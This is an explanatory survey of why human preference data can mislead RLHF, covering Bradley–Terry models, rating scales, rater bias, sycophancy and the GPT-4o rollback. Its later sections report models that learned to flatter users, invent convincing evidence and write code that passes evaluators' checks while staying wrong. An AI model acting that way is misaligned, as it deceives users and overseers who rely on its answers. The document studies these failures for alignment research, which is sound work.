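Human error can give comparisons some information about the strength of preferences, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Suppose each user chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with a reward gap equal to the units above. Users who gain 1 unit from A then pick it only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never pick it. A gets 44% of the votes and B wins. If the same users were three times as sensitive to differences, A would get 57% and win again, so more reliable labellers could lead the developer to choose the worse chatbot.

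### The same rankings with different best policies

The problem can arise even when people don't disagree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves this for a single, perfectly consistent judge. In the paper's setup, a pretrained language model is a fixed set of strategies for answering questions, and further training is learning which strategy to use for which question. The judge can compare the answers from any two strategies on any question, makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. But the model faces far more questions than it can tell apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

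The proof uses voting theory, with questions as voters and strategies as candidates. Deciding which questions to treat alike is like drawing electoral districts. The table gives numbers for a small example from the paper, with three questions that the model can't distinguish.

| Strategy | Usefulness on easy question 1 | Easy question 2 | Hard question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
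| Check the work | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Search exhaustively | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this setting, RLHF picks the strategy that wins the most comparisons. Answering directly wins four, checking wins three and searching wins two, so RLHF picks answering directly, even though checking is more useful overall.

No method can solve this using rankings alone. If checking were worth only 0.1 on each question, every ranking would stay the same, but the total for checking would fall to 0.3 and answering directly would become the best strategy. A method that uses only rankings has to choose the same strategy in both cases, so it chooses wrongly in at least one of them.

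The general theorem covers every pretrained model of this kind and every method of learning from rankings. For each combination, there is some measure of usefulness on which the best available policy outscores the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, that factor is about 10, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often developers' real goals resemble it.

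The main objection is that real judges make mistakes, which can reveal how strong their preferences are, as in the chatbot example. Zhao and colleagues answer that developers would need to know exactly how mistakes relate to strength of preference. They consider a judge who chooses between two answers in proportion to their usefulness. This judge picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0.5 two-thirds of the time, and picks an answer worth 0.02 over one worth 0.01 just as often. Developers can't tell from this judge's mistakes which question matters more, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

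Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a more familiar example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs about the same reward gap.

### Why reasoning may suffer more

RLHF has worked well for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, but it has helped less with reasoning. The biggest gains in reasoning came from tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result. Zhao and colleagues think their theorem explains part of the difference. A model that reasons well often checks its own work, but in a small sample from DeepSeek R1, the vast majority of these checks served no purpose. On any one question, a direct answer will usually look better, even if a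 policy of checking would get more questions right overall. Checking therefore resembles the middle row of the table.

To test this, the researchers collected pairs of correct answers in which only one answer rechecked its steps. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human annotator, with instructions modelled on OpenAI's. On mathematics questions, it preferred the answer without checking 78% of the time. On LiveBench, a mixed set of reasoning and mathematics questions, it preferred the answer without checking 52% of the time and the one with checking 41%. When the researchers compared only the shortest answers of each kind, the preference on mathematics fell to 72%, so length explains only part of it.

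These figures probably overstate how much comparisons discourage checking. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the pairs excluded cases where checking prevents a mistake. Real comparisons would include some of those cases, and a competent judge would favour the checked answer in them. The judge was also a language model, Gemini, and people may penalise checking less than it did.

### How far below the best average?

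In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average value users can lose when they want different things. They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with the reward gap equal to β times the difference in value. A larger β makes choices more sensitive to these differences. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.) Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the trained policy.

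If each user answers one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

For a β of 5, this is about 2.5, so for some population of users even the best method delivers only about 40% of the achievable average. Adding more users doesn't help, because different populations can produce the same pattern of votes.

RLHF does worse than this. For large β, its distortion is at least about twice the minimum, even without the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. It can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, and several of the selection rules discussed earlier break independence by deliberately pairing good answers with bad ones.

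Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, comes close to the minimum with or without the penalty. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any permitted rival's, rather than fitting a reward model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the average user but not every group of users.

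Gölz and colleagues' limit is less pessimistic than the theorem about strategies because users' mistakes provide enough information to keep it from growing with the number of possible answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. Its limits depend on the number of features rather than the number of possible answers, which matters because language models can write a practically endless variety of answers. Some researchers are more optimistic about RLHF itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply to Gölz and colleagues with the subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

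### How accurate do the numbers need to be?

Suppose the chatbot developer asks 30 users how many units better or worse A is for them. If they answer accurately, the average will be about −3.4, with a standard error of about 1, which is enough to show that A is probably worse.

The answers could also be quite inaccurate and still put B ahead, as long as the users who dislike A report a feeling more than 1.5 times as strong as the users who like it. But if both groups choose the ends of the scale, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and A wins again. A rating scale therefore has to let people distinguish a mild preference from a strong one, and people have to use the scale in roughly the same way.

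A simple model shows what can go wrong when someone rates one behaviour at a time:

$$\text{rating} \;=\; a + b\,q + \text{noise}$$

Here q is the behaviour's quality, a is how generous the person is and b is how widely they spread their ratings. Two people can agree about quality and still give different ratings because their a and b differ. A person's a also falls during a session if they raise their standards. If a robot's walking improves by two points while the person's standards rise by two points, every clip gets the same rating and the reward model learns nothing about the improvement. The order of the clips could have a similar effect, since a clumsy walk looks better after ten falls than after ten good walks. Comparing two clips side by side largely avoids these problems, because the same a applies to both and cancels out.

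Researchers have taken these problems seriously for years but have rarely measured them in this field. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses good-or-bad feedback because fine-grained scores require people to understand the task well. *FRESH* (2020) allows for changes in people's expectations over time, but it assumes these changes rather than measuring them. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for their consistency but gave no figures for how consistent either comparisons or ratings were.

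Christiano and colleagues ran a test that separates human error from the difficulty of learning from scores. They trained a reward model to predict each clip's true total score, which a computer supplied. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks. Human inconsistency can't explain this, because the scores were exact. The researchers think comparisons did better because the scores varied greatly in size, which made them hard to predict. In the Atari experiments, where they had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

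*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people use scales differently. Eight people chose how many grades to use when rating clips of simulated robots. They used anywhere from 4 to 12, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true scores. They may have cared about something the score didn't measure, so this isn't necessarily inconsistency. They found the work easy, rating the overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

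### A slider between two behaviours

Asking people how much better one behaviour is than another shows how strong their preference is, while any tendency to rate everything generously cancels out. Wilde and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a slider. The middle meant no preference, and each end meant a strong preference for one of the robot's two paths.

They assume that the position of the slider, ψ, is proportional to the reward gap until it reaches an end:

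$$\psi \;=\; \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\alpha\,\delta}, \quad \text{limited to between } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

δ is the largest reward gap between any two paths. α is the fraction of δ at which the person moves the slider all the way, and it can differ from person to person. Real people are less precise, so the model then adds random noise and rounds the result to the nearest mark on the slider.

The coffee robot shows how much a slider could add. In the earlier example, two comparisons showed only that m, the penalty per minute, is between s and 2s, where s is the penalty per spoonful. Suppose the owner instead puts the slider at 0.1 when saving a minute costs one spoonful and at −0.1 when it costs two. The two gaps must then be equal and opposite:

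$$m-s \;=\; -(m-2s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 1.5\,s$$

The learner can work out the exact trade-off from these two answers without knowing α or δ. Noise would make the result less precise, and if the slider were at either end, the learner could infer only that the gap is at least αδ.

Wilde and colleagues first simulated a driving task with ten features and 20 questions. They compared the slider with a three-way choice between A, B and "about equal". They ran each method 284 times, once for each combination of 71 sets of preferences and four values of α. The main measure was alignment, which is 1 if the learned weights have exactly the right proportions and around 0 if they are no better than a guess.

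| How the learner chose questions | Alignment, three-way choice | Alignment, slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

These figures come from the paper's text, and its appendix gives slightly different ones, such as 0.79 and 0.90 for information gain. A slider with random questions did almost as well as a three-way choice with questions chosen by information gain. The robot's actual driving had less room to improve, because the three-way choice with information gain already produced 97% of the best possible reward. The slider raised this to 100%.

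The simulated noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, or one mark on the sliders that people later used. When Wilde and colleagues fitted their model to three real people, a noise level of 0.35 fit best. In simulations with noise of 0.3, sliders still did better than comparisons on alignment and reward, but were hardly any better at predicting new answers.

They then asked people to teach a robot arm to serve a drink. Participants' preferences could depend on which drink the robot served, how fast it moved, how high it lifted the drink, where a pan was and whether the drink passed over the pan. Each person worked remotely, answered ten questions per method and then rated how well the robot's best path matched their preferences. Participants also answered ten more slider questions, which tested how well the learner could predict their answers. The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability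 the learner gave to those answers, so closer to zero is better.

| Participants | Questions | Answers | Prediction score | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Random | Three-way | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 18 | Random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 | Information gain | Slider | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 14 | Information gain | Three-way | −46.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 | Information gain | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 |

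Sliders clearly improved prediction. With random questions, they led the learner to give each new answer about 4.5 times as much probability on average, assuming natural logarithms. Testing on slider questions might favour a learner trained on them, but sliders still did better when the researchers repeated the first study's analysis with three-way choices in place of half the test questions.

People's satisfaction with what the robot did was slightly lower with sliders in the first study and slightly higher in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The robot had only 120 paths to choose from, so ten answers of either kind may have been enough to find a good one. People also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5 in the two studies, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for the three-way choice. That is a fairly large drop on a five-point scale,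 though Wilde and colleagues call it minor, and it could matter more to someone answering thousands of questions.

### Putting a price on better answers

Whitfill and Slocum showed people pairs of language model answers and asked how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people gave an amount for each of more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer, which would add about half a minute to a seven-minute comparison.

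In one experiment, people judged two versions of a model that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better answer to each prompt, gave an amount for each, and then said which version they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the version they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred version 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the amounts captured some of what the choices left out.

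Training a full model produced less impressive gains. The model trained on amounts preferred the better answer in 51.6% of new pairs, compared with 51.1% for the model trained on choices. Weighting the pairs by how much people would pay widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained on amounts did worse, at 56% against 67%. Both models were weak on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, where the model trained on amounts beat GPT-4 5.9% of the time and the model trained on choices beat it 3.8% of the time.

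Nobody paid anything, and people are often more generous with imaginary money. A dollar also means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers. This puts everyone on a similar scale, but it erases any real difference in how much people care overall. In the chatbot example, that difference could be why A is worse.

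### Grades as an order

A grade such as "much better" gives some information about how strong a preference is without requiring an exact number. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to use it. One requires a larger reward gap for pairs with a stronger grade. The other replaces the usual label of 1 for the winner with a smaller number. If "much better" becomes 0.9 and "slightly better" becomes 0.6, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at reward gaps of 2.2 and 0.41, respectively. The developer has to choose these numbers, so the reward model learns the developer's guess about how much stronger one grade is than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead proposes ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories.

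R4, a method by Kharyal and colleagues, uses only the order of the grades. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward and compares the ranks with the grades. Suppose three clips have grades of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and training adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce it. Because only the order matters, a person can use four grades or twelve, and the steps between them don't have to be equal.

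In simulations of six robot tasks, R4 learned faster than three comparison methods and an older rating method on three tasks, and reached higher final scores on four. Each method had the same number of labels, although a comparison requires someone to watch two clips and a rating only one. R4 also beat the older rating method when both used the eight people's ratings. But the researchers didn't collect comparisons from these people, and they trained a separate reward model for each person, so they didn't test R4 on combined ratings from people who may use the scale differently.

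R4 also discards much of the information about strength, because "terrible", "good" and "excellent" have the same ranks as "fair", "good" and "excellent". Ignoring the distance between grades protects the learner from people's uneven scales, but the chatbot developer needs that distance.

### Mixing types of feedback

Developers could use comparisons to learn which answers are better and a smaller number of ratings to learn how much the difference matters. Zhao and colleagues point to a result in voting theory which implies that this could remove most of the worst-case loss in their theorem. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from a thousand strategies to a million only quadruples it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people could flag especially bad answers or give the strength of some preferences. The result assumes that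 the ratings reflect real usefulness, and they leave open how to collect ratings that do.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a type of situation, and comparisons between such descriptions. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind, using 10,000 examples, and proposed combining the models in an ensemble.

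When the feedback had no errors, no kind was best on every task. The two kinds based on descriptions generally produced the best policies, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. On three tasks, some kinds of feedback matched an expert policy trained on the true reward, while on others, such as the swimmer, all of them did much worse than the expert.

A program produced all the feedback, and it made the ratings by dividing the true scores into ten equal bands. Every simulated rater therefore used the scale the same way and never changed standards. The experiments show that a learner can use good ratings, but not whether people would supply them.

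## Why can consistent human answers still miss what matters?

Even if people used a rating scale in the same way and gave the same answers every time, their ratings could still favour the wrong behaviour. Such ratings would be reliable, because people would agree with themselves and with each other, but they might not be valid. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low has the same problem. Ratings are valid here if they measure what people would want after thinking it over with all the relevant facts.

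### A shared bias can raise agreement

Suppose a user tells a chatbot something false. One answer corrects the user and the other politely agrees. If people would prefer the correction on reflection, with a reward gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of them choose it. Two people picked at random would then choose the same answer 61% of the time.

Now suppose the agreeable answer is so pleasant to read that everyone unconsciously adds 4 to its reward. Its reward is now 3 higher than the other answer's, so 95% of people choose it, and two people give the same label 91% of the time. A developer who judges labels by how often people agree would think the second set was much better.

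Collecting more labels doesn't correct the error. With 100 labels, chance moves the share favoring the agreeable answer by about two percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.2. The share therefore settles closer to 95%, when it should be 27%. The reward model's fit won't reveal the error either. Xing points out that if people add a fixed amount to an answer's reward, for example because its format is familiar, the Bradley–Terry model still fits their choices exactly. The extra amount becomes part of the learned reward.

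Real labels are often not very reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers, and they agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices, only 56% of the time. After some of their choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had picked it, and asked why it was better. They didn't notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

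Developers sometimes ask people to explain their choices, and the experiment suggests that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a considered preference. The 91% figure is not an error rate for labels, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling.

### Close, or just hard to see?

People can also miss a difference because it takes effort to find. Xing models this with a default tendency d and an attention level k:

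$$\text{log-odds of choosing A over B} \;=\; d + k\,g$$

Here g is the true reward gap, the one people would report if they had taken in everything relevant. The attention level k determines how much of that gap affects their choice. The default d covers everything that sways them regardless of the gap, such as which answer comes first. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes that d is zero and k is the same for every pair.

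The formula simplifies an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. The harder the information is to get, the lower k is. For example, k is high for an incoherent answer, which is easy to spot, but might be near zero for a fluent answer with one dangerous error.

Suppose 55% of people choose A, which means log-odds of 0.2. There are at least three possible explanations:

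| Explanation | Default | Attention | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are about equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| B is better, but people like A's style | 1.2 | 1 | −1 |

A million more comparisons would measure the 0.2 more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right. An exact 50–50 split is just as ambiguous. Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices perfectly, so a larger reward model can't solve the problem using comparisons alone.

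By the earlier calculation, finding the better answer takes about 270 labels in each of the first two rows. In the first row, that would be a waste of money because the answers are nearly equal. In the second, one label would be enough if people gave the pair full attention, since 98% of them would then choose A.

Developers could look for clues outside the labels, such as how long people take to answer. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much the bars differed in closeness to the target. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices provided almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while their response times provided 0.035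 bits.

That is still very little information, although labelling software could record it for free. Judging bars is also much simpler than judging a long answer. Someone who overlooks a subtle error might choose quickly and confidently, so their speed would make the wrong answer look clearly better.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Low attention does the most damage when it varies between pairs of answers. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps A is a technical answer that few people can follow, while B and C are written plainly, so it's easy to see that B is better than C. The example assumes no default tendency. Its units for attention and log-odds are small, so people make many mistakes.

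| Pair | True gap | Attention | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | ½ | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Most people choose the better answer in every pair. To fit a reward model, set C's reward to zero and call the other two rewards a and b. When log-odds are small, minimising the cross-entropy loss is almost the same as minimising the squared errors:

$$(a-b-1)^2 + (a-1)^2 + (b-5)^2$$

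Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2 and 2b − a = 4. The solution is a = 8/3 and b = 10/3, so the reward model ranks B first.

The direct comparison puts A one unit ahead of B. But A beats C by one unit and B beats C by five, which suggests that A is four units behind B. This indirect evidence uses two comparisons, so it gets half the weight of the direct evidence. The fitted gap between A and B is the weighted average, (1 − ½ × 4)/1½ = −2/3.

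The result also holds when the log-odds are larger. If each unit is 0.4 log-odds, then 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 88% choose B over C. Solving the equations exactly gives A a reward of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. More labels from the same people would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

If raters paid equal attention to every pair, the log-odds would be proportional to the true gaps and the ranking would be correct. Uneven attention could also help explain the circular preferences that Xing found in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

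### Length, confidence and agreement

People can see at a glance whether an answer is long or sounds confident, so length and confidence are likely to sway them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were wordy or assertive. It also cites a study in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote long answers of lower quality.

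A reward model may also learn to favour longer responses when the labels are bad. When Wu randomly reversed half of the HH-RLHF labels, which left them with no information about quality, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The standard accuracy test can miss smaller numbers of bad labels, since reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

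Much more of the research concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs using 23 features and tested which predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

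Researchers wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions. For each prompt, people without internet access compared an answer that explained the mistake with one that agreed with it. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so a wish for flattery can't explain why they sometimes preferred the agreeing answer.

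The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the truthful one 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was a correction without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

Newer work suggests that the bias depends heavily on who does the labeling. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how strongly answers in three human datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

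| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour, so the second row is no cause for concern. The preference for agreement was also weak overall, and in all three datasets the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. This is good evidence against the idea that people always reward flattery.

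The last row is more worrying because Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured answers that agreed with wrong moral or personal claims. Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values, used annotators from five countries, who slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even rewarding agreement for good reasons may teach a model that agreement is good in general.

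In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when the learned reward favours agreement with a user who is wrong. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, this depends on the log-odds that people choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them, averaged across pairs of such answers. Suppose the agreeing answer wins nine pairs with 55% of the vote in each but gets only 5% in a tenth pair. The average is (9 × 0.2 − 2.9)/10, or about −0.1, so the reward favours correction even though agreement wins most of the pairs.

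They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Biased labels may not explain all of this, since a reward model that doesn't know the right answer could make the same mistake.

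People may also prefer answers that affect them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. Those given a version that tended to take their side became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They still rated the answers as higher quality and trusted the chatbot more.

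Some of these people may have been in the right. But in two other experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. The effects were larger, at 43% and 62% for feeling right. If these participants had been labelling training data, they would probably have chosen the sycophantic answers, and their labels would have looked consistent.

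### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues measured how training on imperfect approval affects a policy. They used two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena or one that learned from people who had judged answers to the same kind of question without a time limit. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

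| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judges | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave hardly any more correct answers after training than before. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

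These models are far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had little time. But when the researchers instead trained on whether the answers were actually correct, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem therefore came mainly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace test. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers got the highest satisfaction rating, but the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

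### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially thought that this signal, combined with other changes such as those to memory and the use of fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

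OpenAI gave no weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 30%, the honest answer wins by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A small change in weight reverses the preference without any change in either signal.

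Replacing comparisons with ratings, such as a thumbs-up, doesn't remove this kind of bias. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up records how someone feels right after reading the answer, and they may feel differently a week later. In its first note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

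OpenAI's pre-release tests had the same weakness. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It sided with the users and completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

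OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releasing models and may block a release because of testers' concerns, even when users like the model. The incident is the best-known real case of the problem, but it's weak evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published separate results for each.

### Would more time, expertise or AI help fix it?

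Many of the people in these studies were in a hurry, lacked expertise or were judging answers about themselves, so better conditions could help a lot. In the attention model, more time and expertise raise attention, k. If A is truly 4 points better, 55% of people choose it when k is 0.05, and 88% do when k is 0.5.

A strong default is harder to overcome. In the first example, people added 4 to the reward of an agreeable answer that was really 1 point worse. The log-odds of choosing it are 4 − k, where k is attention, so attention would have to rise from 1 to 4 just to produce an even split. More time might also weaken the default, but people who enjoy hearing that they were right may enjoy it just as much after ten minutes.

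Extra attention can make a ranking worse if it goes to the wrong pairs. In the three-answer example, suppose attention to the comparison between B and C starts at 1 instead of 5. The fitted rewards are then 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B, which is the right order. If people are then helped to see the difference between B and C more clearly, that attention rises to 5 and B is ranked first. So an aid that makes easy comparisons easier, without helping with the hard ones, could do harm.

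The experiments offer some support for giving people more time to judge. In Wen and colleagues' check, three to five people working without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, and training on those answers worked. But these people chose between fixed options, which is easier than judging a persuasive argument from the policy. The reward model trained on untimed judgements of arguments still produced a policy that misled people, although those people had only three minutes.

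Expertise also helps, but only up to a point. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced in Python, yet they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. OpenAI's testers noticed something that ordinary users had missed, but they couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and the company overruled them.

AI assistance might help people find errors they would otherwise miss, but Xing leaves for future work how much AI help or extra time would increase the information in people's choices. An AI judge that replaces people can have biases of its own. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and pressed them to change it, a typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Many of these models are now old, so newer judges may do better.

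The instructions given to an AI judge also affect what a model learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

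Developers can also change who judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people with a mistaken belief will favour answers that agree with it. The figures for wrong moral claims fit this idea, since Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of this difference. Using separate judges would still remove only part of the bias, because they may share the prompt writer's misconception.

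If the labels can't be fixed, developers can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false claim by the user. When training changes the policy only slightly, the right penalty is about the average amount by which the reward model overrates agreement. If agreeing answers score 0.6 higher than corrections on average, the developer subtracts about 0.6. But applying the penalty requires a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong, and on hard questions the labellers often can't tell.

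## What is lost when preferences are reduced to one number?

Even when someone answers "the left clip is better" carefully and without bias, the answer leaves out the reason. The behaviour in that clip may have been faster, safer or tidier, but the reward model is trained only on the choice. It also has to combine everything that person and the other raters care about into a single number for each behaviour.

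### Crediting the wrong feature

Suppose a robot should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every training pair, the big box is red and the small one is blue, and the person always prefers the clip where the robot picks up the big box. A reward for redness fits these labels as well as a reward for size. If the robot later sees a big blue box next to a small red one, it may pick up the small red one.

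Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use this example to argue for collecting a short reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their software turns each clip into a list of numbers φ and each reason into a list ψ of the same length, then splits φ in two:

$$\varphi \;=\; \frac{\varphi\cdot\psi}{\psi\cdot\psi}\,\psi \;+\; \text{the rest}$$

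The first part is whatever in the clip matches the reason. Training makes this part predict the person's choice and pushes the rest to give both clips the same score, so colour should no longer explain the choice.

They tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, except in the test pairs, where the colours were swapped. The table shows how often the reward model still ranked the right clip higher, averaged over the tasks. Both columns are for models trained on several tasks at once.

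| What the model received | Tasks | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical description of the scene | 2 | 71% | 88% |
| Numerical description of the scene | 4 | 86% | 88% |
| Camera images | 2 | 42% | 85% |
| Camera images | 4 | 71% | 99% |

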